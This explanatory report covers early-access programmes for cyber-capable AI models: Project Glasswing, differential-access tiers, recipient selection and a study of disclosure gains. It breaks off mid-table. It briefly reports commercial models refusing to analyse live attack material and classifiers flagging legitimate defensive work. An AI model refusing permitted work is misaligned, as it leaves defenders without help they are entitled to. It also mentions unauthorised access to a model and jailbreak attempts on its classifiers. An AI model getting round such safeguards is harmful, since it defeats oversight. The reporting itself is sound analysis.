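# Early access to advanced AI models: who is chosen, who benefits, and whether smaller institutions are reached

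## What early access programmes are and why the choice of recipients matters

An early access programme lets chosen organisations use an AI model before the general public can, or without the public getting access at all. These programmes cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Since April 2026, developers have run them mainly because the newest models can find flaws in software faster and more cheaply than people can. That month, the AI company Anthropic opened Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations, weighted towards large US firms, access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important code first.

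A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the working code or method that uses it. A patch changes the software to remove the vulnerability, but it protects only those who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers were already using when it became public, though many writers use the term loosely for any flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

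### Why one model serves both attack and defence

A model searches for vulnerabilities by reading code, guessing an input the programmer did not foresee, running the code on it and checking what breaks. The same finding can help a maintainer write a patch or a criminal write an exploit. Exploits also have a legitimate use, because proof that an attack works helps a maintainer decide which of several hundred reports to deal with first.

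A developer cannot simply train a model to refuse everything that sounds dangerous, because that would also block people investigating attacks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked commercial models to analyse material from a live attack. They refused, so it turned to GLM 5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

Researchers have not settled whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) left the question open in February, but noted one disadvantage for defenders. Operators of critical services need to know that a tool is reliable before they adopt it, and there is no standard method for showing them that, whereas attackers can do without such assurance. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) judged that attackers would gain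 more in the near term, because AI reduces the steps and time needed to find a flaw, write an exploit or trick an employee much more than it speeds up checking alerts, coordinating teams and repairing systems across an organisation. It listed access controls among the ways to buy time, but expected them to become less effective as open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, spread.

The case for early access is that if attackers will get the capability anyway, some defenders should have it first. The choice of defenders then matters a good deal.

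### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Early in 2026, for example, Anthropic's researchers used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for flaws in the code of the Firefox browser. Within 20 minutes, SC Media reported, the model had found a "use-after-free" flaw in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. In this type of flaw, a program keeps using memory it has already given back, and an attacker who puts their own data there may be able to take over the program. Human researchers confirmed the flaw, checked a patch Claude had written, and reported the flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

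Mozilla's engineers then had to confirm that the problem was real. Many earlier AI-assisted reports had been false alarms that wasted open-source projects' time, but these reports came with short test cases that let the engineers reproduce each flaw quickly, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*. The fix shipped in Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026, along with fixes for 21 other flaws from the same search. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 as high severity. According to Anthropic, that was equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in all of 2025.

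In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a software flaw and the software's maker normally keep the flaw private until they publish it. CERT/CC, a long-standing clearing house for vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the ideal sequence in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker confirms the flaw and gives a date for the patch, and the two publish on the same day. Sometimes a government agency acts as go-between. According to AFCEA, a defence-communications association, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) collects and analyses reports, works out a remedy with the maker, helps to get it applied and then discloses the flaw. CISA's stated goal, in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, is for everyone involved to disclose simultaneously.

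Releasing a patch can increase the danger for users who have not installed it, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, makes the general point that every disclosure that helps defenders also informs attackers. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so most of its users received the fixes quickly. CERT/CC advises that for flaws in critical infrastructure it may be better to coordinate all the way out to the organisations that run the systems, whereas for a mobile app it may be enough to tell the developer.

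Organisations are slow at the last step, installing patches. For its 2026 breach report, the telecoms company Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled the flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, which should be among the first they fix. CyberScoop reported that they had fully fixed 26 percent, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and that the median time to a complete patch had risen from 32 days to 43. The figures predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so organisations were already falling behind when it began.

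Finding software flaws has become relatively cheap. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, cites a scan of the OpenBSD operating system that cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. Checking a repair is harder. The group also describes a test of ten AI coding set-ups on 63 real crashes. The best wrote correct patches for about 71 percent of them, up from about 52 percent a year before, yet around a fifth of the patches passed every automatic check and were still wrong. Some changed what the program did, and others hid the symptom without fixing the cause. That error rate will probably keep falling, but for now the people most likely to catch a bad patch are those who know the code. For commercial software, they mostly work for the company that owns it, which is a practical argument for giving large software makers access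 first.

### Staged release before 2026

Developers held models back before they worried about software flaws. The practice began with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only a small version because it was concerned that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. In a May update to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI named two practices: staged release, which meant publishing a family of models gradually so that people had time to study each one, and partnership-based sharing, which meant giving the larger versions early to selected partners in AI and security.

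By August four research institutions were analysing the unreleased full model, and OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 on their own. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and gave approved customers access for approved uses. One reason was that only larger companies could afford to run such a big model themselves, and OpenAI hoped a hosted service would make it available to smaller businesses. Tens of thousands of people applied to the academic access programme, which started with a very limited number of researchers. OpenAI removed the waiting list in November 2021, crediting better safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). The image generator DALL·E 2 went from 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in March 2022 to open sign-up that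 September, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). In March 2024, OpenAI gave only a small set of trusted partners a preview of its tool for creating custom synthetic voices.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places such choices on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open, and describes a tension between concentrating power and reducing risk. In the early cases, this concentration did little harm. Partners mostly studied the model or built products with it, and a scholar without access to GPT-3 in 2020 lost some time on a project. Being left out of a cyber programme can do more harm, because recipients get protection and those left out face the same attackers without it.

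### The differential access proposal

The fullest plan for choosing recipients is *Asymmetry by Design*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published in May 2025, almost a year before Project Glasswing. It popularised the term differential access, which means giving different users different levels of access to the same capability, usually so that defenders get it before attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* argues that developers had looked closely at how criminals might misuse a capability but had seldom considered which defenders could safely use it.

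A developer following the plan first grades the model's skill at cyber tasks from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced nation state), taking its highest score in any one area as the grade. The developer then sets a goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source code, grades the defenders who could help meet it, and chooses one of three approaches.

| Approach | Meant for | Who gets the model | Typical checks | Drawbacks the authors concede |
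|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities | Anyone, with active help for defenders who matter most | Basic sign-in, light monitoring | Weak oversight, so some misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Verified users, in tiers; everyone else gets a version with safeguards | Identity checks, activity logs, regular review of tiers | Delay and paperwork; a wider gap between rich and poor defenders |
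| Deny by Default | The highest risks, such as giving petty hackers the skills of a state | A few selected defenders; at the extreme, only the developer and governments | Background checks, security contracts, constant monitoring | Less outside research; poor defenders stay exposed; most are unprepared if someone steals the model |

The approaches overlap, and a developer may combine them. In all of them, the more capable a model is, the more mature the defenders who receive it should be. Maturity covers an organisation's security and compliance record and its capacity to adopt new tools. Defenders are also graded on criticality, meaning how much other people depend on them.

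The two grades produce three groups. "Keystone defenders", such as Apple, Microsoft and the large cloud companies, score high on both. "Low-maturity critical actors", such as many energy and water operators, matter a great deal but have little capacity. "Force multipliers", such as independent security researchers, are skilled, but no essential service depends on them. The first two groups share top priority, and force multipliers come next.

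### Why the maturity rule favours strong institutions

The rule is reasonable because anyone with access to a dangerous model becomes a target for theft, and an organisation that cannot protect its own passwords will not protect that access either. As evidence of maturity, the paper accepts security certificates, outside audits, staff with AI expertise, written policies on AI, a record of resolving incidents, and membership of an information sharing centre (a body that passes threat warnings among organisations in one sector). All of these require money or staff time, and large institutions usually have them already for other reasons, so the criteria favour large institutions even if nobody intends that.

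Choosing recipients by criticality can also favour large organisations. The general definition of criticality includes keeping essential services running, which would cover a small hospital. But the detailed criteria include market share, number of users and the number of businesses that depend on the organisation, and a hospital with the only emergency room in its county scores poorly on these.

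The plan gives priority to low-maturity critical actors, but it also strongly advises giving advanced access only to defenders who meet a baseline of moderate security, working oversight and experience with incidents. Many of the weakest operators would fail that baseline. Energy operators, for example, often have decades-old control systems and no AI staff, so the plan recommends that developers focus on the firms that supply and guard them, which in practice means those firms get the access instead.

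IAPS is not alone in proposing that access narrow as capability rises. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, do the same and keep the top tier for vetted organisations. They would have regulators or an independent body assign the tiers, whereas IAPS leaves the choice largely to developers. That might be fairer, but a small institution would still have to pass the vetting. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) observes that if only a few organisations can run a model, nobody else can easily judge its false alarms, the quality of its patches or which kinds of project benefit. The developer also becomes a chokepoint, able to decide who gets something others need.

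IAPS had warned that tiers could widen the gap between well-funded and poor defenders. It pointed to water utilities, schools and health care providers, which are attractive targets but can barely afford basic security. Its proposed remedies include lower prices, reserved computing capacity and technical help. A developer could also offer a weaker tool made from the restricted model, or let security contractors use the model on behalf of many small clients. Under Deny by Default, the model's owner could stage realistic attacks on other organisations' systems and report the weaknesses it finds, without handing the model over. A companion paper, *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, covers what governments can do to support such schemes.

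Ee and Kraprayoon, two of the people who wrote the proposal, returned to it once real programmes existed. Their paper *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) argued that restricting access, by itself, only gives defenders time. Past trends suggested that open-weight models follow the frontier by about eight months, but training skilled security staff can take years, so an institution with weak security cannot build mature defences in that time. They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for turning models into tools that a hospital or utility can run, and send engineers to install them. They doubt that the market will do this alone, because security companies have little incentive to build for small, scattered customers. A US programme called UPGRADE is already spending more than $40 million on automatically finding and patching security flaws for hospitals.

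### A global bank and a 25-bed hospital

Two imaginary institutions illustrate the effect. One is a global bank with several hundred security engineers, a lot of its own software and a 24-hour monitoring centre. The other is a rural hospital with 25 beds, no security staff and one employee who looks after the computers. The hospital buys all its software.

Under Promote Access, the bank and the hospital can both sign up the same afternoon. The bank connects the model to its code, and its engineers check the findings and test the repairs. The hospital has no source code to scan, because its patient records system and infusion pumps run on other companies' software. Its one IT employee might ask the model whether the firewall is set up sensibly, which would be well worth doing if there is an hour to spare. Price also matters, and Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy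 with Differential Access*, put the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the defensive advantage goes to those who can get the best systems, pay for them and operate them.

Under Manage Access, the bank can supply the certificates, the logs and a named person accountable for each user, so it probably gets one of the upper tiers, with fewer safeguards. The hospital has done nothing wrong, but it cannot show that anyone oversees its use of AI or has handled an incident, because nobody there does that work. It keeps the public version, which may refuse questions a defender needs to ask.

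Under Deny by Default, even the bank may not get a place, since a developer with only a few might give them all to makers of operating systems and security products. The bank has a fair chance if finance counts as critical, but the hospital has almost none. If neither gets a place, both must wait for patches from the companies that were chosen, but the bank has staff to install them the day they arrive.

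Being offered access, using it and becoming measurably more secure are different things. Under Promote Access, the hospital has been offered access, and someone counting sign-ups would record it as reached even if it never used that access or became more secure.

### Direct use and spillover

A small institution can benefit from early access through direct use, where it runs the model on its own systems, or through spillover, where it benefits without having access itself. Spillover most often comes from a patch to software that the institution shares with others, but it also includes cases where a security contractor uses its own access to protect a hospital that has none.

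Spillover is the more realistic way for the hospital to benefit. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* found that part of Glasswing's benefit spread beyond the firms with access, because researchers whom the model displaced moved on to other code. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt also expect broad benefits from programmes whose members make software that nearly everybody runs. They add that patching every flaw is often unnecessary, and that it disrupts hospitals and utilities, which need their systems running all day. But a hospital that delays an important patch can end up worse off than before the patch was released, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

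Patches also don't fix weaknesses in how an organisation sets up and runs its systems. NIST, the US standards agency, counts poor procedures and internal controls as vulnerabilities along with faulty code, in definitions that CERT/CC reproduces. IAPS reviewed five attacks or campaigns against infrastructure, including the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid, and judged all five to be wholly or mostly failures of set-up. In the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel network, the weak point was a remote login protected by a password but no second proof of identity. No software maker could have fixed that with a patch, because someone had to examine the company's own systems and turn on the second check.

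## Project Glasswing: how Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Fortune had reported on the model in March, after Anthropic accidentally made public a draft post that described it as far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its ...*).

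*Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement, explains why Anthropic held the model back. Only the most skilled people were still better than the model at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks of testing, it had found thousands of serious ones, mostly without human guidance. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it expected other developers to build equally capable models soon. It therefore gave the model to a group of defenders first and planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model in the meantime.

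In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. For attacks, the evidence favours Anthropic. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (Anthropic, May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the multi-stage attacks simulated by the UK's AI Security Institute. Schneier's claim about finding flaws has more support, since Anthropic acknowledges in the same update that many public models can already find large numbers of them, though not the most sophisticated. So an organisation without access to Mythos Preview still had useful tools.

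### The launch partners and the money

Anthropic named twelve launch partners, counting itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft run large cloud services, and Apple, Google and Microsoft make operating systems and browsers. Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia make chips and network equipment, while CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. The Linux Foundation supports open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the twelve. Anthropic gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

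The partners and the other participants could draw on up to $100 million in usage credits. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are fragments of text, which developers count to measure a model's use). Amazon, Google and Microsoft both received access to the model and offered it through their own cloud services.

Anthropic donated a further $4 million to open-source groups: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Credits pay only for running the model, whereas a donation can pay someone to check a report and repair the code. By May, Anthropic was saying that the bottleneck was checking reports and repairing code, not finding flaws. It provided up to $25 in credits for every dollar it donated, so most of the help was for finding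 flaws, which had just become easy.

### The selection rule

Anthropic has explained its selection rule only in general terms. Its programme page, *Claude Project Glasswing*, describes the partners as responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) is a little more specific, stating that priority went to internet-critical companies and open-source maintainers whose software and services affect hundreds of millions of users.

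There was no general application form. AWS account teams contacted organisations on an approved list, and open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source. Others had to ask Anthropic for access, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying for it. Asking is much easier for a large company that already has an account manager at Anthropic or AWS than for a town water utility.

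Anthropic gave its fullest statement of the rule on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the organisations it had picked, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It has not said how it made the estimate or whether it used 100 million as a cut-off.

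A rule about codebases selects organisations that make widely used software and excludes those that only use software, however much people depend on them. For example, a rural hospital would not qualify, but the company that makes its patient records system might.

The June group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors that Anthropic said its first group had not represented well. But many of the new partners were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits that maintain code for others. A "healthcare" partner could therefore be a hospital chain or a firm that sells software to hospitals.

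### Why Anthropic favoured software makers

The main argument for the rule is that one repair can protect many users. Anthropic reasons that fixing the partners' code lowers the risk for every organisation that relies on it, and so for billions of people. Hospitals that could never have found a flaw in their patient records system can still install its maker's patch. The maker also has the source code and the right to change it, whereas a hospital that found the same flaw would have to report it and wait for a fix.

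Access is also easier to guard when fewer users have it. Even with the short first list, though, a few people in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

It is hard to think of a better way to allocate the first fifty places for dealing with flaws in widely used code, but the argument is weaker for other security weaknesses. Anthropic also expected partners to use the model for penetration testing, which means staging an attack on a system to find its weak points, and for testing finished programs without their source code. An organisation that writes no software could benefit from both. For example, a staged attack might have caught the weak remote login at Colonial Pipeline. Glasswing partners could run such tests on their own networks,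 but this would not protect anyone else.

### Entry requirements and secrecy

To get access, each organisation in the June group had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which Anthropic did not publish. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic also declined to name the new participants. Without a list of members, outsiders cannot tell how many hospitals or utilities were included, or check whether Anthropic applied its rule consistently. Schneier complained that Anthropic withholds details and just says "trust us". He was talking about the programme's results, but the complaint applies at least as well to how Anthropic selected participants.

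At first, confidentiality agreements also limited what partners could share. An Anthropic spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the partners had asked for these agreements. In May Anthropic loosened them so that partners could share findings and good practice with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*. Until then, organisations outside the programme had less chance to learn from partners, which was one of the ways they were supposed to benefit. Soon after the change, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote in a letter that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

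The US government also had a say in the programme's size. In late April the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations to the first 50 or so. It feared misuse, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all without slowing the government's own use. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional participants with the government. The June expansion, about five weeks later, was twice the size of the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic said the expansion followed several weeks of close work with the government, among others, but did not say what had changed.

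### CISA's late arrival

CISA, the US cyber defence agency, was notably absent from the first group. Two people told Axios in April that it did not have access, although the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence, did. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly using the model as well. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos*.

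Nobody has publicly explained CISA's omission, which may have had as much to do with the agency as with Anthropic. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, and the president had proposed cutting its budget by up to another $707 million. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in late May that the agency had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. Axios could not establish whether the turmoil had kept CISA from moving faster to get access.

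The gap mattered most to organisations outside Glasswing. Security teams at power companies, banks and other critical operators often look to CISA for warnings and advice on what to fix first. For the first two months, CISA had to advise them about a model it could not use.

CISA got full access in early June, but an official said it still had no clear instructions from the White House on how to use the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By early July one of its teams was scanning government code, and two people said the scans had already uncovered many vulnerabilities. Reuters could not establish how much code the team had covered or how serious the flaws were, according to its report in Insurance Journal, *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). Because the team was scanning the government's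 own software, the scans did little directly for utilities or hospitals.

### The public release of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released one, Claude Fable 5, and said its safeguards were now good enough, but did not explain what had changed.

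Anthropic launched the same model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, was available to those who already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. The older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside bug hunters found no universal jailbreak, a method of defeating all the safeguards, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

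For people outside Glasswing, Fable 5 was a big improvement in most work but a much smaller one in security. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept it from making any progress on attack tasks. The classifiers also flagged some legitimate work. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios the company was being deliberately conservative at launch. So a defender who needed to know whether a flaw was exploitable would probably get an answer from the older model, while a Glasswing partner could ask Mythos 5.

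Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both versions, which was 40 percent of the Mythos Preview price. Within days the US government forced Anthropic to suspend both versions, and Fable 5 did not return until around the start of July.

### Claude Security and other indirect routes

Anthropic's main security tool for organisations outside the programme was Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. It opened as a public beta around the start of May and ran on Anthropic's public models. Customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks. Anthropic said this went faster than open-source patching largely because the companies were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

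On 21 August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run the scans. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company thought this was safe because the greatest risk comes from people who can prompt the model directly and try to steer it towards an attack. A Claude Security user chooses code and gets a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but cannot ask the model for an exploit. A person must approve every patch.

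This opened Mythos-level scanning to companies whose software has far fewer than 100 million users. They still needed a Claude Enterprise plan and their own code, so an organisation that buys all its software gained nothing directly.

The same day, Anthropic also announced a fund of $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software, starting with a small number of large grants. It said it would also let security companies build Mythos 5 into their products, so that customers would receive an alert or a patch without prompting the model themselves. This second measure looks the most promising for hospitals and utilities, because many already buy such products and would not need to learn a new tool. In August, though, Anthropic described the work as early.

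### The Cyber Verification Program

The biggest change in who could use Mythos came on 6 October, when Anthropic added Mythos 5.1 to its Cyber Verification Program and split the programme into three tiers. Since the spring, the programme had let vetted security workers use Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms as they stood in early December.

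| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | What applicants must show | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | Proof of identity, a description of their security work; for organisations, multi-factor login and access keys that last no more than seven days | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
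| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Stronger login, background checks, company-controlled devices, and evidence of professional security work | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | All the Red Team controls, malware protection on managed devices, and a reason why Red Team Access is not enough | Up to 25 | None |

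In the lowest tier, Anthropic asks applicants who they are and what security work they do, and no longer asks how many people depend on their code. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source project can apply with a passport, a phone and a paid subscription. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days.

The upper tiers are closer to the maturity rule in the IAPS proposal. A company's in-house team needs evidence such as a security certificate, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. Small testing firms have a separate route and need at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and proof of recent client work.

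Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access. Anthropic and the US government together review each new application for that tier in depth, and Anthropic warns that running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. The April and June recipients kept the widest access because Anthropic had already selected them, using criteria it never published in full.

By early December the newest version was Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted defenders can use it through any of the three tiers, and life scientists through a separate programme. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. Claude Security also runs on it.

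A 25-bed hospital with one IT employee could now apply for Defense Access. It would have to confirm that it uses multi-factor login, and from 15 December it would also need phishing-resistant login. The employee would have to describe the hospital's security work and find time to use the model. The hospital might do better to hire a security firm. Anthropic allows approved firms to use Claude on a customer's behalf if their own staff run the model and review the results before handing them over. Each such service needs separate approval. Anthropic does not say in its guide how many small organisations have applied or been approved.

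Small defenders also started much later. In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If such models arrived in December, the earliest date in that range, a small organisation that joined in October would have had two months to prepare, compared with eight for a launch partner.

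## What the first recipients gained and what reached everyone else

The first organisations to get Claude Mythos Preview found far more flaws in their software than before. Anthropic said that by 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, compared with the 22 that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped it find for Firefox 148.

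Public records lag behind these totals, but they also rose steeply. According to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), large organisations published about 1,500 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos. But OpenAI had started a similar effort by then, and the models anyone could buy were also improving. Estimating what early access added therefore requires comparing recipients with firms that couldn't get the model.

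### Comparing firms with and without access

For *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (November 2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London matched publicly disclosed security flaws to the firms whose products they affected. He used all 176,384 entries published from January 2024 to October 2026 in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international register that covers most such flaws, and added 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database. Each CVE entry gives a date, the affected products and often the finder's name. For data on attacks, he drew on two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used, one from CISA and one from the security firm VulnCheck.

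Thirteen organisations count as recipients: the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of cheap home routers. Anthropic bars companies controlled from China, so none of them could join at any point. It also bars Russian firms, but the nine in the data had only ten flaws between them in the period studied, and adding them to the comparison group did not change the results.

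Chinese firms are not an ideal match. The 27 best-known ones published about five flaws a month each before the launch, against 29 for a recipient, and Chinese rules require makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Mosk therefore compared growth rates instead of levels. In simplified form, the model is:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

Here N is the number of flaws a firm published in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always publishing more than Lenovo, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected all firms at once. "Access" equals one for a recipient from the month it joined and zero otherwise, so β measures the recipients' extra growth.

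The estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Their growth rates were roughly the same in the months before the launch, and when Mosk tested a launch date one year earlier, the effect disappeared. Mosk also checked whether China had started to hide flaws after April, which would have made the recipients look better than they were. But Chinese makers published more flaws in their own products after the launch, 62 a month compared with 46 before.

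### How much disclosure rose

Between October 2025 and September 2026, β was 0.784, which means the recipients' disclosures grew to about 2.2 times their earlier level relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm per month. Thirteen firms is a small group, but a test designed for small groups suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about twice in a thousand tries.

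The number of flaws that could do the most damage rose to about two and a half times its earlier level, and the number that an attacker can use over a network without a password roughly doubled. Recipients do not appear to have been clearing out old reports. That would have raised the median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it, but the median fell from 75 days to 22.

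Mosk ran a second comparison with 26 large firms from outside China that were not launch partners: security vendors, software companies, makers of chips and network equipment, and five banks. They resemble the recipients much more closely. Anthropic admitted about 150 unnamed organisations on 2 June, and some of the 26 may have been among them, so this comparison has to stop in May. It shows a rise of only about 40 percent, with a wide margin of error.

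That figure is probably too low. For most recipients it covers only the first two months of access, when the gap with the Chinese firms was also still modest. The comparison group also seems to include at least one firm that already had the model. Cloudflare, whose network speeds up and protects websites, is one of the 26, but in May Anthropic cited it as an example of a partner and said it had found 2,000 bugs. Anthropic never published the names of the forty-odd extra organisations it admitted in April, so Mosk had no list to use to exclude them.

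### How much of the rise came from Mythos

In February, Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone outside the barred countries could buy. When Mosk added a separate term for the months since that release, the estimated effect of Mythos access fell from about 120 percent to about 63 percent. This test slightly understates the effect of Mythos, because partners were already using it in March and the new term includes that month's gain. Even so, a fair part of the estimated 120 percent gain may have come from a model that a small software company could also have used.

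Flaws credited to recipients' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, and this eightfold rise is the clearest sign of Mythos's effect. But flaws credited to outside finders rose from 18 to 54, a larger absolute increase, and most outsiders had no access to Mythos. Most of that increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Mosk doesn't know what tools they used, though it would be surprising if none of them used public AI models. The finder of many other flaws is unknown, so the in-house share may well be larger than the third that the credits suggest.

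The gains were also very uneven. Microsoft and Google together account for about two thirds of the flaws the thirteen recipients published from June to September. Microsoft went from publishing about 100 a month to almost 600. Leaving out any one recipient changes the overall estimate only slightly, but the number of extra repairs depends heavily on these two firms. This is good news for small institutions, because a rural hospital or a community bank very likely runs Microsoft's software on most of its computers.

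JPMorganChase, the only bank among the thirteen, has no entries in the register, before or after. Banks mostly write software for their own use, and flaws in such software seldom become public. The method therefore cannot detect any gains at the bank, and it would miss gains at a hospital or water utility for the same reason. The only evidence for institutions like these is anecdotal. Anthropic reported that the model helped an unnamed partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made spoofed phone calls.

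### Fixing speed at software makers

If recipients were finding twice as many flaws, their engineers might have fallen behind on fixing them. Mosk checked for this in reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and records the dates. Compared with other makers, recipients did not become slower at fixing these flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE, which package Linux for other organisations to run, still took a median of one day to ship a fix after a recipient's flaw became public.

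Both measures leave out flaws that were still awaiting repair. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra published flaws a month across the thirteen firms, while Anthropic's partners had found over 10,000 serious ones by late May. The two figures cover different sets of organisations, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a reliable count of the backlog. But many known flaws were probably still unpublished and awaiting repair, which fits what Anthropic said in May about the bottleneck.

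### Exploitation by attackers

After the launch, attackers used a smaller share of the flaws that recipients published. The table gives the share before the launch and Mosk's estimates of the change relative to each comparison group.

| When attackers used the flaw | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month of publication | 1.4%, down 0.9 points | 1.6%, down 0.6 points (not statistically significant) |
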